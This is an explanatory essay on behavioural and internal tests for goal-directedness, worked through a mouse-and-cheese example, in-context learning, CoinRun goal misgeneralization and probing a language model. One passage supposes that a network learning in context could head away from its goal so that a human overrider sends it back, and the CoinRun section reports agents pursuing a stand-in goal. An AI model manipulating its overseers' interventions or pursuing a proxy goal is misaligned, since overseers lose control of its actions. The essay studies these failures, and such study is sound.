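### Beliefs that have to keep up with the evidence

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor (2021) ask for more than a blanket. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, they let an observer assign a belief to each internal state, along with a model of how the hidden world produces the system's inputs. The assignment must then pass a consistency condition. Whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives when applied to the old belief and that input. (Inputs that the system supposedly considers impossible impose no condition.)

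Suppose a relay closes after every low reading and opens after any other. As before, "closed" means an 82% chance of cold weather and "open" means an 11% chance. If the weather stays the same all day, 82% is correct after one low reading. After a second low reading, Bayes' rule gives 95%, because each low reading multiplies the odds of cold by 4.5. But the relay is still closed, which means 82%, so this interpretation fails.

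Now suppose the weather changes at random before each reading, with cold and mild equally likely. Earlier readings are then useless, so the right answer after any low reading is 82%, and the interpretation passes. To have consistent beliefs about weather that lasts all day, the device would need to keep a running total of its readings.

Under this condition, each belief constrains the next, so an observer who assigns beliefs carelessly will run into a contradiction. That can't happen in the derivation from the free energy principle, where the belief matches the correct distribution by definition.

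However, it rules out interpretations more easily than it rules out systems. An observer can always suppose that the system considers its inputs irrelevant to the weather. Bayes' rule then never requires the system to change its belief, so every internal state can have the same one, such as a 50% chance of cold. Even a rock passes if it is interpreted as a reasoner that learns nothing because it assumes its inputs are uninformative.

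The remedy is to specify in advance what the beliefs are about and how the inputs depend on it. With the sensor's original odds, a relay jammed shut fails the test, because its belief would have to change with the readings but the relay stays in one state.

Even if the relay passes the test, that doesn't show what goal, if any, it pursues. Biehl and Virgo's later version of the test adds actions and a goal. But if the observer may choose the goal and the beliefs after seeing the behaviour, McGregor and colleagues' result about contrived beliefs limits what that version can exclude.

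## What the tests say about the same policy after training ends

The free-energy and maximum-entropy tests come from different fields but share most of their mathematics. A soft-optimal policy, the kind that maximum-entropy researchers use to turn a goal into a forecast, is one that minimises a free energy. For a policy π, a utility function U and a rationality parameter β, this free energy is

F(π) = −β × E[U] − H(π),

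where E[U] is the expected utility and H(π) is the entropy of the policy's choices. Take the mouse that sees which side the cheese is on and heads for it 80% of the time. With β = ln 2, its expected utility of 0.6 contributes −0.416 and its entropy contributes −0.500. The total is −0.916, or −ln 2.5. (The 2.5 is the sum of exp(β × utility) over the two moves, which is 2 for heading towards the cheese and 0.5 for heading away.) No other policy does better at this β.

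| Chance of heading for the cheese | From utility | From entropy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.42 | −0.50 | −0.92 |
| 95% | −0.62 | −0.20 | −0.82 |
| 100% | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The random mouse and the perfect mouse both score 0.22 above the minimum, and that gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each policy and the soft-optimal one. Similarly, a belief's variational free energy exceeds the surprise of the evidence by the belief's divergence from the exact posterior. The only difference is that the unknown here is an action rather than the weather.

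### Choosing as a kind of inference

This lets us treat a decision as an inference. Suppose a light always comes on when the mouse heads for the cheese, and comes on a quarter of the time when it heads away. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees the light should put the probability that the mouse headed for the cheese at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. In general, if the chance of the light rises exponentially with β times utility, inferring the action from the light gives the soft-optimal policy. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this method *control as inference*.

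In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compared control as inference with active inference, the free-energy theorists' method of building agents. They found that the two differ mainly in where they put the goal. Control as inference adds an extra variable, like the light, and leaves the model of the world unchanged. Active inference instead puts the goal into the model itself, as an expectation of seeing favourable things.

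The two kinds of agent therefore explore differently. Expected free energy subtracts expected information gain, so an active inference agent seeks out informative observations. If the agent's senses are noiseless, the information gain equals the entropy of the *outcomes* of a course of action. In the T-shaped maze, for example, the cue's 0.7 nats come from its two equally likely colours. A soft-optimal policy gets its bonus for the entropy of its *actions*, so it explores by varying its moves at random.

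The contrast between outcomes and actions is only partial, however. When an active inference agent scores a fixed sequence of actions, there is no action entropy to count. But when Millidge and colleagues rewrote active inference for policies, which can respond to what happens, they got the same action term that control as inference has.

*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control under partial observation and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats active inference as a form of control as inference. The tests for goals therefore differ less in their mathematics than in what they compare and what they vary. Only the causal test changes the consequences of a system's actions.

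### A mouse that always goes right

These differences matter most for a policy that has stopped learning. In the mouse's original icy world, a frozen policy that always goes right finds the cheese on 70% of trips, which is the best any policy can do. If the cheese is then moved so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the policy will keep going right, however many trips it makes.

| | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left |
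|---|---|---|
| Direction the policy takes | Right | Right |
| Trips that find the cheese | 70% | 30% |
| MEG towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MEG with a sign for success or failure | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Surprise of finding the cheese | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Surprise of missing it | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Under the causal test, the policy is not an agent after training ends. The rule stayed the same when the cheese moved, so the causal graph has no arrow from the cheese to the rule.

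Unsigned MEG is at its maximum in both worlds, even though going right is the only optimal policy in the first and the single worst policy in the second. The signed version at least shows that something has gone wrong.

Under the free-energy definition of preference, the mouse's preference has reversed, like that of the thermostat wired to an air conditioner. Finding cheese used to be the less surprising outcome, and now missing it is, although nothing in the mouse has changed. Beck and Ramstead accept a similar consequence when they define types of object by the statistics of their boundaries. Those statistics include both how the object responds to its surroundings and how the surroundings respond to it, so the same policy in two worlds can count as two types of object.

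### Scoring two worlds together

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well on distribution only because it happens to correlate with the system's true goal. They suggest that studying behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish the two goals, but leave this to future work. A small version of this test for the mouse on ice takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

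Suppose the cheese is usually on the right for half of all trips and usually on the left for the other half. Fit one soft-optimal model to both worlds, with a single β, and tell the model which world it is in. In either world, the better direction finds the cheese 40 percentage points more often than the other, so the model takes the better direction with probability

b = 1/(1 + exp(−0.4β)).

The policy that always goes right takes the better direction in one world and the worse direction in the other. The model's average log probability for its moves is therefore

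½ ln b + ½ ln(1 − b).

This average is highest, at −0.69, when b is 50%. Random guessing also scores −0.69, so the MEG is 0. A more rational model does worse. With b at 90%, for instance, the average falls to −1.20 because the model is badly wrong about every trip in the second world.

A mouse that goes right in the first world and left in the second always takes the better direction. An infinitely rational model predicts it perfectly, so the mouse keeps the full score of 0.69. The two mice have the same score in each world separately, but scoring the worlds together distinguishes them completely.

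This is the ordinary MEG score in a larger environment, where a coin toss selects the world and the model is given the result. But someone has to choose how likely each world is, and the score of the mouse that always goes right depends heavily on that choice.

| Share of trips with the cheese usually on the right | MEG of always going right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
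| 75% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0 |

Training has the same weakness. If the cheese is usually on the left in only 1% of training trips, always going right finds it on 69.6% of trips, against 70% for a mouse that switches. Few training methods would reliably detect that difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that if too few training situations distinguish the intended goal from a stand-in, a policy that pursues the stand-in can still be approximately optimal on average. The paper proposes focusing on regret in the worst situation instead. For always going right, that regret is 40 percentage points, however rare the second world is.

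Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices also gives a different result in the second world, where the cheese has moved. Suppose the mouse goes right on all of 100 trips. If the cheese is usually on the right throughout, a device with one habit predicts this as well as an agent does, so the odds are even. If the cheese moves after 50 trips, the device still predicts the record equally well, but an agent would have to have made mistakes on half its trips, so the odds in favour of a device rise to about 10²⁹ to 1. For a mouse that switches sides when the cheese moves, the odds are again 26 to 1 in favour of an agent, provided that the device can have a separate rule for each world.

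Measuring MEG across two worlds is still a much weaker test than the full causal one. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes the mouse made dizzy by cheese fumes, but that mouse also scores 0.69 on MEG because its moves suit both worlds. Adding a world where its direction has no effect wouldn't help, because every policy does equally well there and MEG is 0 whatever the mouse does.

The result also depends on which worlds the experimenter chooses. The experimenter could move the cheese and also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Going right would then find the cheese 70% of the time again, so the frozen policy would look just like one that had adapted.

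### What training adapts and what it leaves behind

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally isn't. In the mouse's world, if an engineer retrains the policy after the cheese moves, the new policy goes left. If the engineer also makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the cheese no longer leads training to favour either direction. Training therefore adapts to the cheese because of what the policy's choices bring about, as their definition of an agent requires. Training and the policy it produces get 0.69 when scored as a single system over the two worlds.

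The policy alone scores 0, which seems correct for a policy that always moves right. Most of what looks like pursuit of the cheese therefore happened before the policy was frozen.

Kenton and colleagues exclude the trained policy because it no longer changes. This could mean that its parameters are fixed or that its behaviour is. Even with fixed parameters, a system's behaviour may still depend on everything it has observed so far, just as people adapt although their genes stay the same through life.

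### Networks that learn without changing their parameters

Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy takes the form

π(action | present state, context),

where the context is a growing record of past states, actions and rewards. The parameters stay fixed, and the policy adapts to an unfamiliar task only because the record changes. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) draws the obvious conclusion that any adjustment must come from the network's ordinary processing of the new context.

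Suppose an engineer trains a network on an equal mixture of the mouse's two worlds and then freezes its weights. The network stays in one world for a series of trips and observes only whether it finds the cheese on each trip. Finding it is evidence for the side the network chose, and missing it is evidence for the other side. The evidence from each trip favors the better side with probability 70%. The network does best by choosing the side that most of the evidence favors, and it may as well go right when there is a tie.

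| Trips so far | Chance of taking the better direction next | MEG across the two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.25 |
| 7 | 87% | 0.31 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.37 |

With more trips, the score approaches 0.69. The first row matches the row for the policy that always goes right, because the network has no evidence yet and goes right by default.

A comparison in the original world alone is misleading because it ranks the mouse that always goes right above the network that learns. The mouse scores 0.69 there, while the network scores only 0.37 after nine trips because a run of bad luck sometimes sends it the wrong way.

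The network scores low early on because it lacks information that the soft-optimal model in this calculation has, namely which world it is in. If the model instead has only the network's own record, it can predict every choice after an odd number of trips, when there are no ties, and the score is 0.69. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* makes a similar correction by measuring a system against what its abilities allow.

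The causal test now gives a different result as well. The network will settle on going left after the cheese moves, so there is an arrow from the cheese's location to the network's rule. If the experimenter carries the network to a random square regardless of its choice, it finds the cheese half the time, wherever the cheese usually is. Its record then contains no information about the cheese's usual location, so its choices stop depending on that location. Within the limits of the experiment, the network meets both conditions for caring about the cheese with its parameters frozen.

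It passes partly because of what it can observe. Suppose a second network sees where the cheese was after each trip and has learned to go to the side where the cheese usually is. If this network is carried to random squares, it may well keep following the cheese, since nothing in its training taught it to stop. If it does, its response fails the condition about the choice's effects, so Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would not label its choice as a decision. The two networks also respond differently if the ice becomes very slippery. The first finds less cheese on the right and switches to the left, even if its training never varied the ice. The second keeps walking towards the cheese and sliding away from it.

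The result also depends on how long the experimenter lets the network remember. The test finds an agent if the context lasts from one trip to the next, but not if someone clears it before every trip, because the network then always makes its first move, which is to go right. This is the earlier problem of what counts as an episode, and here it has a practical answer, which is to test the system in the setting where people will use it.

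### How a frozen network can run a learning algorithm

There is now good evidence that networks of this kind exist. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) proved that a single layer of a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can carry out an exact step of SARSA. SARSA is a standard learning algorithm that estimates what each action is worth and corrects the estimate based on what happens next. With other parameters, the same layer can carry out a step of actor-critic learning.

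Suppose the mouse estimates the value of going right at 0.7, and the cheese then moves. On ten trips to the right, the mouse finds cheese three times. The average error is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a SARSA step with a step size of 0.5 lowers the estimate to 0.5. More trips bring it down towards 0.3, and the mouse learns from occasional random trips to the left that going left now has a value of 0.7. The network's parameters contain the procedure for making this correction, and the procedure never needs to change.

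Liang and Lai also trained networks to imitate these updates on randomly generated decision problems. The trained networks developed the structure described in the proof and improved policies on new problems almost as well as the original algorithms did. Training is guaranteed to find this structure only when the parameters start close enough to a solution and the training problems are varied enough.

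In this set-up, the network outputs the new estimates, and a separate rule uses them to choose actions. Whether the system counts as frozen depends on where we draw its boundary. The network alone is a fixed function, but if we include the estimates, the policy changes after each batch of experience.

Other networks seem to adapt without following a textbook algorithm. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. The transformer learned new environments from its context. It stored intermediate calculations alongside its memories and used them when it had to decide, a strategy that matched neither learning the value of actions by trial and error nor planning with a model of the world. The causal test can still be applied to such a network, even though someone looking inside it would probably not find a standard planner, because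 the test needs only the network's responses.

Whether a system adapts after training also affects how people can control it. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a human can override an agent's decisions, an optimal agent will take this into account. In the mouse's world, a human who reverses the mouse's choice three times out of four has the same effect as very slippery ice. A fixed habit would not change in response, but a network that learns from its context could start heading away from the cheese so that the human sends it back toward it, even if no human interfered during training.

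### Is a lookup table a strange particle?

In Friston's typology, a strange particle is a system whose actions affect its internal states only through its senses. Almost any policy that alternates between sensing and acting meets this condition. An observation changes the internal state, which produces an action, and the action changes the surroundings, which produce the next observation. The internal state can be that of a neural network or a relay, or it can be the current row of a lookup table.

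A network that learns in context may be the exception. Its context usually includes a record of its own actions. If that record goes straight into the network's memory, the actions directly affect its internal state, and the network fails a condition that a thermostat meets. A modeller can avoid this by counting the record as something the network senses, much as a person can sense their own arm moving, but then whether the network passes depends on how the modeller labels the record.

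Friston and colleagues attach further conditions to the definition in *Path integrals*, and these exclude some policies:

- **No noise inside.** A strange particle must be conservative, so its own states can't fluctuate at random. A deterministic program qualifies. A policy that picks moves at random doesn't, unless the modeller counts its random number generator as part of the surroundings. Friston and colleagues mention a similar move for noise in the senses.
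- **An inside that registers what it senses.** They derive beliefs from a mapping in which different sensory histories lead to different internal histories. A policy that always goes right because nothing inside it ever changes has only one internal history, so it can't label different beliefs. A lookup table with a row for every history does this perfectly.
- **Beliefs about its own actions.** The internal history must encode a probability distribution over the system's actions as well as its surroundings. Once the mapping exists, however, the theorists assign this distribution by definition, so it excludes nothing more.

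Their equations also describe smooth motion in continuous time, so applying them to a program requires some adaptation. The conditions exclude the most trivial habit, but the lookup table still meets them.

Some free-energy theorists do want to exclude it. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) divides behaviour into three kinds. *Reactive* behaviour responds to the present without anticipating the consequences of acting. Examples include thermostats and a learning program that looks up the value of each action in a table. *Sentient* behaviour, in the paper's technical sense, comes from choosing actions by expected free energy, which requires a model of their consequences. *Intentional* behaviour also aims at a particular end state. The system works backwards from that state and penalises moves that lead to dead ends.

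The theorists developed the distinction between sentient and intentional behaviour after an experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. Nobody knows what such cells find rewarding, so the experimenters instead delivered unpredictable noise whenever the cells missed the ball. In simulations, an agent that planned only by expected free energy learned to play but failed when the game became harder. Its performance recovered when it worked backwards from a goal. The theorists suggest that the neurons may be sentient in this sense but not intentional, that insects may also be sentient, and that mammals may be intentional.

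This is a more useful classification than the wiring condition because it depends on how a system chooses. But it conflicts with Beck and Ramstead's definition, also from the free-energy literature, which treats two systems as the same type of object if their boundaries behave the same way, whatever is inside them. A planner and a table of its choices would therefore be the same type, although only the planner works out the consequences of its actions.

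### Five systems compared

The table shows the test results for each system without its makers. The rock's second world has a wider pipe, the thermostat's has an air conditioner in place of the heater, and the one for the three policies has cheese on the other side. The two worlds are equally common, and the MEG scores are for a single decision.

| System | Strange particle? | Adapts when its actions have other effects? | MEG in its usual world | MEG across two worlds |
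|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | Probably not, as nothing inside it seems to act | No, it stays the same size | 0, as it has only one option | 0, for the same reason |
| Thermostat | Its wiring qualifies, but its behaviour is reactive | No, it keeps switching on in the cold | 0.69, if following the reading is the only way to keep the room comfortable | 0, if its rule does as much harm with the air conditioner as it does good with the heater |
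| Policy that always goes right | Its wiring qualifies, but it fails if nothing inside it changes with what it senses | No, only retraining would change it | 0.69, as going right is the only optimal policy | 0, as it is right in one world and wrong in the other |
| Network that adjusts within an episode | Yes, if its record of past actions counts as something it senses | Yes, if its memory lasts long enough to learn of the change | 0.37 after nine trips, as bad luck sometimes misleads it | 0.37 after nine trips, rising towards 0.69 |
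| Lookup table of that network | Yes on the same terms, though whether it is reactive is disputed | Yes, until it runs out of rows | 0.37 after nine trips, as it makes the same choices | 0.37 after nine trips, but it can't improve beyond its last row |

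## Whether behaviour can tell apart policies that act alike

A lookup table that copies a planner's outputs gets the same score as the planner on every behavioural test. The causal test and the calculation of MEG across two worlds compare what a system does in different circumstances, but they use only its actions. If the table copies the planner's actions in every circumstance the experimenter tries, it passes whenever the planner does.

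How much this matters depends on how much of the planner's behaviour the table copies. If the two match in every possible situation, nobody will see a difference in what they do, and someone who only wants to predict them can ignore how they work inside. Their inner workings still matter to an engineer who wants to change what the system does. A planner may store the value of cheese in one place, so she can make it fetch crackers by editing a single number. In the table, she would have to rewrite every row that leads to cheese.

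If the table matches the planner only in the situations tested, the two may behave completely differently elsewhere. Nearly all real copies are partial in this way, because complete tables are too big. The 2,046-row table described earlier covers episodes of only ten steps. Thirty steps would take more than 2 billion rows, and a hundred would take about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

From these numbers, we can infer a little about a program's mechanism from its behaviour. A program that fits on a laptop and does well in whatever hundred-step episodes an experimenter picks can't be a complete lookup table, so it must contain some shorter rule. But its behaviour may not show which rule. If the cheese has always been on the right, for example, the rule could be "plan a route to the cheese" or "go right".

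### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell's result that many rewards fit the same policy has an exact form, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take as their starting point. It applies to an optimal agent in a known environment, when the observer knows the agent's whole policy. Let R list the reward for each state, P_π the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a the same probabilities if the agent always took action a, and γ the discount factor. Then R fits the policy exactly when, for every action a,

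(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it sticks to its policy. So the condition means that the agent could never gain by taking some other action once and then going back to its policy.

Each of these inequalities excludes some rewards, but a region of them usually remains. That region always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

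Amin and Singh show how an experimenter can shrink the region by changing the environment. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through y when doing so doesn't lengthen its path. The experimenter can tell these explanations apart by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it does value y. In another, it prefers y when reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most 4, which indicates how much it values each.

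An experimenter who can build any environment can recover an agent's reward as precisely as desired. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament in which the agent chooses between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If it turns down a 50% chance of the best state but accepts a 75% chance, the state's value lies between 50% and 75% of the way from the worst state's value to the best's, and more gambles narrow this range. Many of these choices fit into one environment, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The procedure can't determine the reward's units or zero point, but these never affect behaviour.

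The procedure assumes that the agent knows how each new environment works, acts optimally in all of them and always values the same states. The experimenter must also be able to make any action lead to any state with any probability, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. They also studied grids in which the experimenter can only move walls. The most valuable square was worth 10, and even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of some square by more than 5.

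A frozen policy that always chooses right breaks the assumption of optimality. It heads towards the cheese in one of the mouse's worlds and away from it in the other, so it can't be optimally seeking or avoiding cheese in both. It might still value being on the right. But if the ice becomes so slippery that choosing right usually moves it left, it still chooses right, and only indifference is then consistent with its behaviour. The experiments usefully show that the policy doesn't optimally pursue anything on the list, but we can't use them to predict what it will do next.

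### When the system may also be irrational

If we don't assume the system is optimal, better experiments no longer solve the problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a policy into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

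For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the possibilities include these:

| What the mouse values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese | It takes the best action |
| Avoiding cheese | It takes the worst action |
| Each move it actually makes | It takes the action with the best immediate reward |
| Nothing | It heads for cheese whatever the reward |

All of these predict the same moves in every environment, so no experiment on the mouse's behaviour can separate them.

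Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the right one either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the reward and the planner together. Running the planner on the reward converts any explanation that fits the behaviour into the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into one of the last two rows of the table. Those rows are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Turning "wants cheese and chooses well" into "hates cheese and chooses badly" takes only two minus signs, so those two explanations are also about equally simple.

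This assumes a programming language in which such conversions are short. The paper also argues informally that the explanation of human behaviour most people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones, because human biases take a lot of information to describe. That argument may not apply to a small trained network with one obvious task.

The result is less damaging for prediction than it sounds, because two explanations that give the same moves in every environment predict equally well where the mouse will go. But the choice between them matters for helping the mouse, since a helper who believed the second row would take the cheese away. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Soft-optimal policies include one such assumption, that a system's mistakes are random and serious mistakes are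 rarer than minor ones. Any test built on this assumption will give misleading results for a system that keeps making the same serious mistake.

### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Even an observer who knows what a system wants may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because the system's beliefs about that situation are unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much past behaviour reveals. They assume that the system acts as if it picks the best action according to an internal causal model. They also assume that the observer can measure how well each outcome serves the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has data on what follows each available action. Their last assumption is that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions match what happens in the training environment.

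Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, B always works and A works half the time. Doctors then start giving everyone another drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the system now choose?

The data don't settle whether B is the better choice, although it seems the obvious one. Out of every 100 patients, 40 were already at that level, and B helps 20 more of them than A does. Nobody has seen how the other 60 respond at the new level. The system might believe that B helps all of them and A none, or the reverse, so its estimate of B's advantage could be anything from 20 − 60 = −40 patients to 20 + 60 = 80. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that both fit the training data exactly. In one, B works for 80% of patients after the change and A for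 20%. In the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%.

When the treatment doesn't itself affect blood pressure, their condition becomes quite simple. Let s be the share of patients who were already at the new level, and g the advantage of B among them. An observer can rule out A only if

s × g > 1 − s.

In the example, g is 0.5, so s would have to be more than two-thirds. Even if B always worked and A never did, more than half of the patients would have to be at that level already. The condition is exact, so whenever it fails, two models exist that fit all the data but lead to different treatment recommendations.

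If the system learns that something about its environment has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action. Data from several environments make the bounds tighter, but they are looser if grounding is imperfect or the system has learned a stand-in for the intended goal. In the example, suppose the system's own measure shows health at least 90% of the time when the intended measure does. B's advantage could then be as low as −0.64 instead of −0.40. If the two measures might be unrelated, the observer can't conclude anything.

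Bellot and colleagues also conclude that behaviour can't show whether a system intends to be fair, in the sense that it believes a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Any record of behaviour is consistent both with a system that believes its decisions make no difference between groups and with one that believes they make a large difference.

These are worst-case results, which allow for every causal model that fits the data, including strange ones. A real system may well have learned that blood pressure has the same effect whatever caused it, in which case B is the right prediction. The paper confirms that extra assumptions like this about what the system learned tighten the bounds, but the observer needs some reason to make them.

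### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of two goals that coincide in training comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

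Langosco and co-authors call this *goal misgeneralization*, where a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. During training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" rewarded the same events. MEG would have given both goals the same score, as would any other measure based only on how often the agent succeeds in the training distribution.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. This result is more encouraging than the case of the mouse in the icy world, where a rare change in the cheese's location hardly affects the average reward. The difference is probably because the CoinRun agent can see the coin and gets no reward for the level if it misses it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level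 learned to find coins anywhere.

Variety doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which an agent continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere, without information about rewards there, and learned to pursue the coin. However, this agent had practice in the new levels, so we can't infer from this result how a frozen policy will behave in levels unlike any it has seen.

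Another maze experiment suggests that there may be no single answer to which goal an agent learned until someone runs the test. The agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and the training reward did not favour colour over shape. In 102 trials with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time.

Langosco and co-authors used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices to separate policies that pursue the wrong goal from those that no longer act competently. Under their definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal only if its reward is low and treating it as pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour better than treating it as a device. They made this comparison in a small grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal. The middle columns show surprise, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

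| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The comparison identifies the policy that gets stuck, but it can't show whether a policy has the *intended* goal. An observer learns that by watching where the policy goes after the goal moves.

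Nobody ran this comparison on CoinRun itself, because it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It is therefore still unclear whether the CoinRun agents pursued the end of the level or just had a habit of moving right and dodging obstacles. Langosco and co-authors say that for their purposes it is enough that a plausible stand-in goal exists. That isn't enough for a test of whether a policy pursues a goal, because the habit may predict the agents' behaviour just as well.

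### Unable or unwilling

A policy that misses the coin may not be pursuing it or may be unable to reach it, and its success rate doesn't distinguish the two. Tom Everitt and colleagues' measure for language models can help because it adjusts for abilities that are tested separately. Suppose random guessing gets 30% on some task, and two models both get 60%. If the first model's abilities would allow 60% and the second's would allow 90%, the first scores 1 and the second scores (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 0.5. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's group found that goal-directedness measured this way was measurably different from performance and generalised across tasks.

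Measuring ability separately distinguishes some models that look alike on the main task. But the ability tests are also behavioural, so a lookup table that copied a model's answers on both the ability tests and the main task would get the same score as the model. A model that held back on both would look weak but fully willing.

Xu and Rivera's classifiers avoid this problem because they read a network's internal activity, which a table doesn't share. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this kind of classifier can work in general. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that the weights have no common signature.

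That conclusion seems too strong. The neurons within a layer have no fixed order, so two networks can work identically with their weights in different orders. This makes it unusually hard to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Giving the networks examples to sort would presumably have revealed their tasks at once. Still, a classifier that recognises a goal in one set of networks may fail on others that implement it differently.

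Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse could learn to search for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. For example, someone who found "yellow" inside one of the maze agents that chose the yellow gem would have to know what else in the world is yellow to predict where the agent would go.

### Reading a goal and changing it

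Finding a signal for a goal inside a network doesn't show that the signal controls the network's behaviour. The CoinRun agents, for example, were trained with actor-critic learning, and the critic's estimates of future reward are the obvious place to look for the agent's goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but being at the end of the level raised the estimate a great deal. This suggests that the agent valued reaching the wall. They then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases. The critic had helped to train the actor, but the trained actor chose its moves without using the critic's estimates. An observer who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong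 behaviour.

Arghal and colleagues faced a similar question with the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model read each grid as text, one symbol per square, and moved one step at a time. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from fully open to maze-like. The researchers recorded the model's activity just before and just after it reasoned about a move.

One set of classifiers, or *probes*, predicted the contents of each square. A small neural network got about 70% of squares right, and up to 76% on grids 11 squares wide, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. The neural network reliably found the goal square but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

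Another probe had to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones.

| What the probe recovers | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Reasoning made the model's next move easier to decode from its activity, but made the map harder to decode. Longer plans were also easier to decode before reasoning. From that earlier activity, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards the immediate choice.

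They then checked whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be luck, since on an open grid two of the four moves often reduce the distance to the goal. 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded map, but about 87% were optimal on the real grid. If the model acted on exactly the decoded map, that map should have predicted its moves better than the real grid did. The researchers reply that picking one position for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. The match does improve when they allow several candidate positions, but allowing more candidates also makes a match easier.

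The model's detours towards a useless key remain unexplained. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Years earlier, Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in agents trained to open chests with keys that were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. The source of that habit is obvious, because the agents had been rewarded for opening chests and needed keys to do it, but the source is much harder to trace in a language model.

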